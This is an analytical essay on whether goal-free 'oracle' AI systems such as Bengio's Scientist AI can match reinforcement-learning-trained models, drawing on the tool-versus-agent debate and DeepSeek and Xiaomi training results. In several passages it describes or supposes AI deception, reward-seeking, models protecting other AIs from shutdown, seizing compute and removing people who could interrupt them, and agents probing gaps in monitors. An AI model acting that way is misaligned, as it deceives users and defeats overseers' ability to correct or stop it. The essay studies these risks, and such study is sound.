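# Can goal-free question answerers compete with answerers trained by reinforcement learning?

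## What is a goal-free question answerer, and what is the competitive argument against it?

A goal-free question answerer, or *oracle*, is an AI system built only to answer questions, with no goals about what happens after it answers. The idea appeals to researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI, because most of the scenarios they fear begin with a system that pursues its own goals. A system without goals would have no reason to deceive anybody. But the strongest answerers of 2025 and 2026 were trained with rewards for correct results, and many of the same researchers suspect that this kind of training produces unwanted goals. If nobody can get comparable answers without it, people might not use oracles even if they are safe.

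### Oracles and agents

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition limits how the system can act but not what it can plan. A system that meets it could still have elaborate plans and, if it were persuasive enough, might be able to carry them out through text alone. They concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous. The stricter definition above also excludes such plans.

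An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, has done the most to turn the contrast between agents and oracles into a research programme. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) break agency into intelligence, "affordances" (what a system is able to do) and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its data has no such preference, but it gains one if its builders put double weight on one class. They argue that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so an oracle could in principle be very intelligent without posing them, provided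 it has no goals.

Suppose a company has a new drug for high blood pressure and asks whether it will beat the standard treatment in a large trial. An oracle uses the chemistry, the animal studies and the small early trials to estimate a probability, say 0.3. It would give the same answer whether the company planned to respond by cancelling the trial or by doubling its budget. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio compared this to a good climate model, whose output is the same even if people do something stupid with it.

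An agent might also answer 0.3, and probably would most of the time, but it would arrive at the number differently. If its training favoured answers that please the person asking, and the head of research badly wants a yes, it may say 0.6. If it aims for a good forecasting record, it may say 0.02, because the company would then drop the trial and no result could count against the forecast. In Bengio's more extreme examples, a system that aims to make accurate predictions forever might lie now to get more computing power later, or get rid of people to make the world easier to predict.

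In the same example, however, an agent that aims at the truth about the drug could ask for a cheap laboratory test before answering, and its answer would then be better than the oracle's. Choosing outputs for their effects makes a system hard to trust, but at least sometimes it also makes the system better at answering questions.

### Two stages of training

Developers build current answerers in two main stages. The first is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The product is a *base model*: a language model trained only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. For a passage of words $x_1, \dots, x_T$, its training score is

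$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which adds up the log of the probability that the model gave to each actual next word. The passage already exists, and nothing the model outputs can change it. A base model asked about the drug will continue the text as some person might have, which could mean a careful assessment or could mean an advertisement.

The second stage, post-training, includes some further imitation of chosen examples, but the important part for oracles is *outcome-based reinforcement learning*. Here the model makes attempts and the reward depends on the result, not on likeness to an example. Training pushes up

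$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an attempt sampled from the model $\pi$, and $R$ is the reward: in words, the average score of the model's own attempts. In practice developers sample many attempts at a problem, score them, and adjust the network so that whatever came before the high scores becomes more likely. The score may come from human raters, or it may be a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking the answer against a known solution, a test or a proof checker. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Any chain of words that ends in the right answer gets reinforced, including chains no person would have written, so the model can go beyond its examples. For the same reason nobody chooses exactly what it picks up on the way.

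The result is the *reasoning model*, a language model trained, usually by outcome-based reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 describes its reasoning models this way. The safety report illustrates the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained that sugar looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model worked through the riddle line by line, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. According to the report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from bigger models alone. The training method has not changed since. OpenAI's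 September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra still covers both pre-training data and grading during reinforcement learning.

Bengio and his co-authors hold that a model of human text is not goal-directed, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback typically make it goal-directed. They think this happens through selection. Over many scored attempts, training keeps whatever raises the score, and one thing that would raise it across very different tasks is a general habit of working out what the grader will reward and producing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. A system with that habit picks outputs for their effect on the grader, which already makes it an agent. If the habit persists after training, it raises the worry about instrumental goals, since having more resources and not being switched off are useful for almost any aim. LawZero's *The Case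 for Scientist AI* puts the argument most simply: training a model to please means training it to "care" about the consequences of its outputs, where "care" means only that the consequences influence the outputs.

The two stages are less distinct than this suggests. Anyone can get some goal-directed behaviour from a base model by writing a goal into its prompt and adding software around it. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that pre-training itself worries him, because a model that imitates people may take over their drives. He pointed to models that had disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown, which he finds difficult to explain by reward. This is in some tension with the claim that plain text predictors have no goals. A possible explanation is that the goals belong to the characters the predictor imitates rather than to the predictor itself, but this may not reassure a user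 who interacts only with those characters.

Reinforcement learning can use different kinds of reward. A reward for correct sums depends only on whether the answer matches an answer key, not on events in the outside world. It is much less obviously a source of goals about the world than a reward for keeping customers subscribed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) excludes reinforcement learning whose reward induces a preference for future states of the world, which leaves some room for reinforcement learning with other rewards.

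### The argument in four premises

Critics tend to put the competitive argument in a line or two. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that Bengio's team will "always be behind" laboratories that let their AIs explore, and adds that reinforcement learning, the most dangerous kind of training, is also the kind that lets AIs learn new causal models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, raised the more general worry that whatever makes AIs intelligent also makes them dangerous. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

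1. The quality of answers now depends on outcome-based reinforcement learning.
2. No goal-free training reaches similar quality at similar cost.
3. Outcome-based reinforcement learning removes what made an oracle safe.
4. Developers and users will take the better answerer, or the jobs proposed for an oracle need near-frontier quality.

The conclusion is that a goal-free oracle will be too weak or too costly to matter.

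It takes all four to get there. Imagine that a base model with a good prompt answered as well as a reasoning model. Then the builders of an oracle could skip reinforcement learning and lose nothing. Or imagine that reinforcement learning did produce the improvement but some other training could produce it too, in which case they would switch. Bengio's hopes lie here. He expects his design to be at least as capable as current models, because its training forces it to reason in explicit steps that it can check one by one. (Distillation, where a student model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger teacher, is cheap and works well, but it is a doubtful example of goal-free training. Somebody has to build the teacher first, and today's teachers had the reinforcement learning.)

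A defender of oracles could instead deny premise 3. If rewards for correct mathematics and working code leave a system with no goals about the world, oracle builders can use those rewards like everyone else, and oracles have no handicap. A defender could also accept the handicap and deny premise 4. Because that premise is an "or" statement, they would have to show both that somebody would choose a somewhat weaker answerer because it is safer and that it would be good enough for the work it was given.

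Premises 1 and 2 overlap. On the view that base models have no goals, text prediction is a goal-free kind of training, so if it were enough for top-quality answers, premise 2 would be false as well as premise 1. It still makes sense to separate them, because premise 1 is about existing systems, and researchers can test it by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. Premise 2 covers every alternative, including those nobody has built, so no experiment on today's models will establish it, although repeated failures of alternatives would make it more believable.

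The premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. Someone who gives premises 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 80 per cent each, and treats them as independent, should give all three together only about 51 per cent. The LessWrong post argues for something like the first three premises but not the fourth, and showing that goal-free answerers would be behind does not show that they would be useless.

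The competitive argument is that an oracle would be worse at answering questions than a system trained by reinforcement learning. This differs from the claim that the market favours agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that a system could in theory be highly capable without being agentic, but observes that economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight still pushes developers towards autonomy. Bengio and his co-authors similarly argued in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries selects for more agentic systems. Those pressures would exist even if an oracle gave the best answers in the world, since customers also want software written and flights booked. The competitive argument is narrower but in a way more damaging, because answering questions is an oracle's only purpose. The demand for agents does bear on premise 4, as a developer who has already paid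 for an agent may see little reason to pay for an oracle too.

### What "uncompetitive" can mean

The word covers at least three situations, and an oracle can be in one of them without being in the others.

A goal-free question answerer may give worse answers than one trained by reinforcement learning with the same compute. The *capability penalty* is the answer quality lost, or the extra compute needed, when developers don't use outcome-based reinforcement learning. Experiments can estimate it.

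Whether an oracle is adopted depends on companies, customers and governments as much as on the system itself, so an oracle with no capability penalty could still go unused. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies have the money to try a different approach but can't spare the attention in the middle of a race. Wiblin, in his introduction to the interview, reports a related criticism that frontier capabilities advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that Bengio's system may arrive too late to matter. Even a good design could fail because of timing and funding. Conversely, a regulator could require an oracle's opinion before certain decisions, and then people would use one even if it had a large capability penalty.

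A goal-free question answerer may also be too weak for a particular job. That depends on what the job requires, and frontier systems matter only if the job involves them. A decent estimate of the probability that a drug will fail is useful even if another system could give a more accurate one. An answerer that needs ten times the compute per answer would be far too expensive for a mass-market chatbot but affordable for a hospital with one question a week. Checking the actions of a powerful agent is harder, because the agent may look for gaps in the check. The 2025 paper requires the checking system to be at least as cognitively capable as the agent it guards, while in the 2026 interview Bengio thought the checking system could use less compute because it specialises in predicting harm. Both can be true if a specialist can match a larger generalist at predicting harm, but that would need to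 be shown.

The main test case is the *Scientist AI*, which Bengio and LawZero are developing. A user gives it a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and it returns the probability that the statement is true, which is 0.05 in LawZero's example. It learns by explaining a fixed body of data in which its builders have separated what somebody said from what is known to be true, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Its designers propose it as a tool for scientists, a check on untrusted agents and an aid to building more advanced AI safely. It makes a good test because Bengio already agrees with much of his critics' case. He once showed a room of specialists a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil", so he is unlikely to dispute that such training endangers an oracle, and he stakes the design on getting equal or better answers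 another way. The 2026 paper proves, under stated assumptions, a bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous system, but competitive performance depends on separate premises. To gather evidence on performance, Bengio plans to train models of under about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data, and to fine-tune larger existing ones. At the time of the interview, he had not yet shown that the design's answers match those of answerers trained by reinforcement learning.

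## Why did earlier writers expect goal-free systems to lose to agents?

People were arguing about whether oracles could compete with agents long before anyone had trained a large language model. The best-known exchange began in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a small research group concerned with superintelligent AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, when he thought it could be a "tool" instead.

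### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to use it or not. He thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that acts on it, they can leave that step out.

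Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an Oracle AI. He read *Thinking inside the box* as describing an oracle that was an agent with its own drive, trapped in a box. His tool has no drives to contain, so it is much closer to an oracle in the strict sense.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. One was that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it can print out what to collect and why, and people can automate parts of the collecting once they have seen it go well. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He didn't really dispute this, but replied that anyone in such a hurry would not stop to apply the institute's safety theory either.

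Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Most of his reply is about safety and expertise, and he allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design. But he also gave reasons to doubt that tools would be the natural way to build AI. Most software, he argued, doesn't advise anyone. A computer reallocates memory without asking permission, and factory robots do the work themselves instead of showing a worker how to move. In most cases, he wrote, "human advice is either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit".

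He also thought that "calculate the best action" hid most of the difficulty. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20. They did mathematics, wrote code and ran it on a cluster of computers. A tool meant to improve on humanity's best answer would need to be able to do original research too.

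Explaining the answer is another difficulty. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the true answer is that it searched billions of positions. Karnofsky suggested in the comments that a fixed procedure could display the plan and answer questions about it. Yudkowsky doubted that a system that plans in an alien way could make itself understood without considering how its statements would affect people's understanding. If he is right, even explaining an answer well requires choosing outputs for their effects on the reader.

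### The economic argument

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made the fullest case against tools. It argues that agents have an economic advantage because they save the time of the person who would otherwise carry out a tool's advice. It also argues that agents give better answers, even to people who only want answers, because they can choose their own computations, data and experiments.

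The economic argument starts from the fact that advice is worth little until someone acts on it. People don't want good directions; they want to be at their destination. The person who acts on the advice takes time, and this matters more as the AI gets faster. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a job takes, and the rest becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

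$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s},$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. If a human overseer causes half the delay at a trading firm, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software gets.

Suppose an analyst needs an hour to prepare a recommendation and a manager needs an hour to approve it. Removing the manager would make the job twice as fast. If an AI does the analyst's work in one minute, the job takes 61 minutes, and removing the manager would make it 61 times as fast. So the faster the AI gets, the more a firm gains by taking the person out, and at some point it will accept an AI that is worse in other ways to get that speed.

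The person may also add mistakes. In "advanced chess", human players team up with chess programs. Branwen reports that the humans once contributed a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions, but that from around 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

In one commercial example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes into account the effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author said this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The example isn't very comforting, because she attributed the gain to the system's ability to lead users "toward a different state".

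*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post from 2014, adds that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. The AI is an especially useful resource for an owner who asks it for the best plan, so the best plan may well be to let the AI act. The owner can still refuse, but would have to turn down the best plan.

The best reply came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could take the form of many bounded services, including one that develops new services, with no general-purpose agent in charge. He accepted that some decisions, such as those in missile defense and high-frequency trading, must be made too quickly for people to be involved. But he thought that quality matters more than speed in long-term strategy, and that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, from which a leader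 short of time could quickly choose. In medical research, ethics and law require people to oversee trials, so oversight is part of the job rather than an avoidable delay.

Having a person choose among plans works better for a defence ministry than for a trading desk. It also assumes that the person's choice improves the outcome. If a manager can't tell which of five excellent plans is best, her approval mostly adds delay, and a competitor may realize this and skip the approval step. Branwen compares such people to drivers who follow GPS directions they can't check.

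Drexler, however, was defending a broader class of systems than pure question answerers. His services include self-driving cars, which act. He also considered reinforcement learning compatible with his model, because he thought that systems trained with rewards need not become agents that seek rewards. If he is right, developers can do without general-purpose agents, but they may still need reinforcement learning, which an oracle's builders may have to avoid.

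The economic argument has predicted fairly well what companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want them that way. But the argument doesn't depend on agents knowing more than tools.

### The epistemic argument

The epistemic argument is less obvious and more of a threat to oracles. It goes roughly like this:

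1. Answering a hard question involves many choices, such as which parts of the input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run.
2. Some of these options are worth far more than others, since most data only repeat what a system has already learned.
3. A system that makes the choices itself, and learns from how they turn out, gets further on the same budget than one that takes whatever data it is given.
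4. It will therefore give better answers, even if answers are all that anyone wants from it.

The size of the advantage is known in a simple case. Suppose a chemical is harmless below a certain dose and harmful above it, and the task is to find that dose to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the possible range. If the test doses are chosen at random, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. A learner that picks each dose to halve the remaining range needs only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ tests. For an accuracy of one part in a thousand, that is about ten tests instead of roughly a thousand. Branwen cites the same difference in growth rates from research on active learning, the study of programs that choose their own examples, but describes it as a result for a toy problem.

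The essay's most striking example is the Go program AlphaGo. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. Then it played against itself, with winning as the reward, and became superhuman. Self-play took it to positions that never appeared in the human games. Branwen thinks expert data usually have such gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. A program trained only on their games can respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human would try it.

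In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Branwen later quoted, Nick Bostrom warned that software that plans its own search for a solution might hit on a plan that begins with getting more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that the safety of tools may be an illusion, and that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers can see what it is aiming for. Branwen used this warning to argue that if such "creative" plans appear only at a high level of ability, a tool that reaches this level will need the same creativity.

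Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to answer, so it can match a tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploration to outweigh the losses. But the proof shows only that an agent could behave exactly like a tool. Whether it will depends on its goals, and the person asking may have no way to check. The proof also doesn't cover two systems with the same limited budget. Branwen admits that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but expects them to win in the long run.

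Much also depends on what counts as an action. Branwen's list includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. But base models are built almost entirely around attention, and giving more weight to one word in a sentence doesn't require a goal about the world. Neither does spending more computation on harder questions, and developers can have a separate program choose the training examples. An oracle can have all of these advantages. It is harder to keep a system free of goals if it learns by trial and error with rewards or runs experiments in the outside world.

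Karnofsky's answer about data collection is a good reply for experiments, because an oracle can be asked which experiment would be most informative. For example, it could give a new blood-pressure drug a 0.3 chance of success and then, if asked, name the laboratory test most likely to change that estimate. People run the test and add the result to D. This makes the oracle slower but no less accurate, and a drug company that runs a few trials a year can tolerate the delay. The reply is much weaker for trial and error on the scale of AlphaGo's self-play, where no person could approve every move.

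Drexler answered that case differently, pointing out that learning and competence are separable, since a system can explore during training and stop exploring before anyone uses it. This is true, but the approach still trains the system with rewards and relies on the finished system having picked up no goals from that training.

### Language models revive the hope

Language models made the epistemic argument look weaker for a while. They learned from a fixed body of text, without running experiments, and could still write code and summarise documents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed treating such a model as a predictor of the world and getting useful work from it by choosing what it predicts. For example, a model given the opening of a paper by an excellent researcher would predict the rest.

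The first of their two questions about competitiveness was whether such a predictor is much harder to build than the alternatives. They thought not, because developers then used the vast majority of their training compute on pre-training, and they guessed that fine-tuning mostly targets abilities the model already has. If fine-tuning only selects which text the model predicts, their approach is close to ordinary practice. If it turns the model into something other than a predictor, developers would have to stop or change the fine-tuning, and the paper's safety methods would no longer apply. They add in a footnote that "all bets are off" if a new paradigm replaces pre-training plus fine-tuning. Outcome-based reinforcement learning has not replaced pre-training, but its growing share of the work casts doubt on their guess.

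Hubinger and his co-authors also asked whether a predictor, once built, could keep up with agents. They wanted it to predict only humans, because a model that predicts what another AI would write might reproduce a dangerous AI. This limits the model to what they call "max human", meaning whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They hoped that the first transformative models would fall below this limit and could help to make later ones safe. Below the limit, they thought planning would give agents no great advantage, because a model can predict people who plan.

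Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about written reasoning. A model that reasons in steps has to break a problem into parts that are easy for it, which may not be the parts a person would find easy. If it imitates human reasoning, it will keep producing steps that suit humans. The researchers call this "overall a serious problem". Their suggested fixes, such as predicting a person with the model's own strengths and weaknesses, risk raising the probability the model assigns to the text coming from an AI. This is a more specific form of the epistemic argument. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is an obvious way around the problem because it rewards whatever steps lead to a correct answer.

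### Predictions about answer quality

The central prediction is that rewards for results produce better answers than training on fixed data with the same compute. Sales of agents and savings in human time don't test this. Researchers could test it by taking two copies of one base model, training one with rewards and the other on more text or worked examples, and comparing them on new questions with equal compute. They should also let the original base model try each question many times. If some of its attempts are correct, the rewards may mainly have made existing abilities more reliable, as Hubinger and his co-authors guessed. If none are correct even after a great many attempts, the rewards have probably added a new ability.

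If the worry about written reasoning is right, a model rewarded for results will find steps that work better for it than human-like steps of the same total length. Testing the claim about experiments requires giving an agent and an oracle the same number of tests, with people carrying out the ones the oracle suggests. If the oracle does as well, the agent's advantage is only speed. Branwen also expects the gap to grow as tasks get harder and computers get bigger, so a gap that shrank from one generation of models to the next would count against the essay.

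AlphaGo already confirms the central prediction for Go. But the rules of Go determine the winner with certainty, and a program can play as many games as its owners can pay for. Mathematics and programming are fairly similar, since a program can check many of the answers. Predicting whether a drug will work in a large trial is different, because checking the answer takes years and is very expensive. Success in subjects where answers are easy to check would therefore be weaker evidence about questions like that.

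## How much of today's answer quality comes from outcome-based reinforcement learning?

Since January 2025, several developers have each published scores for a model before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning, which comes close to a fair test of premise 1. The models improved a great deal at competition mathematics and programming but very little at factual recall. There is less evidence, and it is harder to interpret, for questions that nobody can check quickly, which include much of what people would want to ask an oracle.

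### One training step

Suppose a model gets a competition problem whose answer is 204. It writes eight attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning and a final number in a box. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its boxed number is 204 and 0 otherwise, so the two attempts that reach 204 get 1 and the other six get 0.

A widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then scores each attempt against the rest of its group. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

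$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}.$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A right attempt gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and a wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The training program adjusts the network to make every word of the right attempts a little more likely and every word of the wrong ones a little less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It caps how much one update can change any probability, which limits the influence of a single lucky attempt. The process then repeats with new problems.

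An attempt that reaches 204 through two errors that cancel out gets +1.73 on every word, just like an attempt with no errors. Grading works the same way for code, except that the program runs the model's code on a set of tests.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a model that gets the problem right at least occasionally. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi on its models of that name, describes a filter that discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Rare successes are strongly reinforced, and a single right attempt out of eight gets +2.65. Some researchers think dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed leaving that step out, which would give the right attempts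 in the first example +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, later published in *Nature*) was the first open demonstration that outcome-based reinforcement learning works on a large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for keeping to a simple format, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or more than five million attempts over 10,400 steps.

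R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%. (The first version of the report gave the final average as 71.0%, the figure quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).) Some AIME problems may have leaked into the pre-training text despite DeepSeek's filters. A Chinese olympiad held after that text was collected is a better check. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with more conventional post-training, scored 43.2%.

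Nobody had shown the model how to reason, but its answers got much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. It also mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, it did as well at mathematics but slightly worse at coding. This weakly supports Hubinger and colleagues' worry that the steps most useful to a model may differ from the steps a person would write.

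The starting score of 15.6% is less reliable than the final one, because a base model can fail a question it would have solved with a different prompt. Liu and colleagues found that some Qwen2.5 base models already reasoned well without any special prompt, and that DeepSeek-V3-Base already had the sudden second thoughts that seemed to appear during R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek's researchers point out that the web text used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3-Base may therefore have learned some of its reasoning indirectly from models that had already had reinforcement learning.

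Reinforcement learning can produce excellent mathematics without a stronger model to copy. Microsoft AI tried to keep AI-written text out of the pre-training data for *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) and showed the model no reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began, though it did give the model extra training on mathematics, science and code. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

### Why the starting model matters

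Comparing different models can greatly overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, and its successor MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 71.9, a gain of 53 points. *MiMo-V2.6* is mainly about reinforcement learning, but the new model already scored 58.4 when its reinforcement learning run began. It reached 72.6 during the run, a gain of about 14 points. A smaller version of the model gained 17 points, from 48.7 to 65.7.

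Even the model that scored 58.4 was not goal-free, because Xiaomi had trained it before the run on records of agents carrying out tasks. Those agents were probably models trained with reinforcement learning, in which case the starting score already includes some of its benefits indirectly. A comparison like this can show what one more round of reinforcement learning adds. To measure what the whole technique adds, researchers would have to start from a base model with clean data, and few have done so.

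Longer answers also complicate the comparison. R1-Zero wrote far more per question at the end of training than at the start, and Xiaomi's models also generally wrote more as their scores rose. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation, which a model without reinforcement learning could also use, for instance by making many attempts at each question.

### What it costs

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of computing on H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. The full training of the existing model, DeepSeek-V3, took 2.788 million hours, according to a line from its technical report quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The reinforcement learning therefore added less than 4% to the cost of DeepSeek-V3. Together with the further stages that produced the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, it added about 5%.

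Some developers now devote a much larger share of their training compute to reinforcement learning. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the programming-tool maker Cursor says it scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model it used for its previous release, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Cursor reported that coding ability kept improving, most of all on hard tasks, but did not give compute figures for either stage.

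Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether one counts money or tokens (words or pieces of words). Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model: about 44% on generating attempts, about the same on updating the network, and 13% on grading. In 30 training steps the model would have learned from roughly 100 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 30 trillion used in pre-training. Each of these tokens is expensive, though, because the model has to write it before it can learn from it.

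A controlled experiment with chess suggests why the share might grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then had them solve puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if a model found every move of the solution. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute grew. With little compute, the model was too weak to learn much from rewards, but as compute increased, practice helped more and additional human games helped less.

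But reinforcement learning doesn't replace pre-training. In the chess experiment, models with more pre-training also improved faster once the rewards began, and the same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion weights trained on mathematical text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush likewise reports that better pre-training led to better results after reinforcement learning. Oracle builders benefit because pre-training, which they can use without reservation, contributes a lot to the final results. Their rivals also benefit from every improvement in pre-training.

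OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest models, disclose much less. They don't normally publish their models' scores from before reinforcement learning, or the share of compute it took. Outsiders have to estimate the costs from assumptions. The research group Epoch AI, for example, assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the low end of the reinforcement learning range, the same calculation costs four times as much as at the high end. In another analysis, an Epoch AI author calls the data on how reinforcement learning scales "thin". The direct evidence for premise 1 therefore comes mostly from open models, and people have to guess how far it applies to the strongest ones.

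### Gains by kind of question

DeepSeek's results are useful here because three quite different models share one base. DeepSeek-V3 had conventional post-training, mostly on examples, with some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero had only the rewards for correct answers and format. R1 had those rewards plus about 800,000 examples to imitate and a final stage with rewards from models of human preference. The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* are percentages:

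| Kind of question | Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Competition programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Repairs to real software | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| Obscure facts | SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
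| Obscure facts, in Chinese | C-SimpleQA | 68.0 | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Open-ended requests | ArenaHard | 85.5 | 53.6 | 92.3 |

Performance improved most in mathematics, and more on hard problems than on easy ones. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics problems, and from 78% to 95% on the next level down. This fits Branwen's expectation that the advantage grows with difficulty, although there was also less room for improvement on the easier problems.

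DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, which may explain why the software result looks like an exception. Xiaomi later devoted 68% of its tasks to coding and saw the gains of 14 and 17 points described above. How much reinforcement learning helps with a kind of question therefore depends partly on whether anyone has built the checks and run the attempts.

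Scores on science questions with a settled answer rose less than scores in mathematics, but still a lot. R1-Zero beat V3 by almost 17 points on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, although its training concentrated on mathematics, code and logic. Many of these questions need a long calculation or a chain of deductions, so practice at careful reasoning probably carries over.

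Reinforcement learning helps less with recall. R1-Zero gained about five points on SimpleQA but still got seven questions in ten wrong, and both R1 models did worse than V3 on the Chinese version. Training reinforces successful attempts, so if the model has never read where some minor politician was born, all its attempts are likely to fail and there is nothing to reinforce. More reasoning can sometimes help a model retrieve a half-remembered fact, but it can't supply one the model never learned. An oracle therefore loses almost nothing on questions of this kind by forgoing reinforcement learning.

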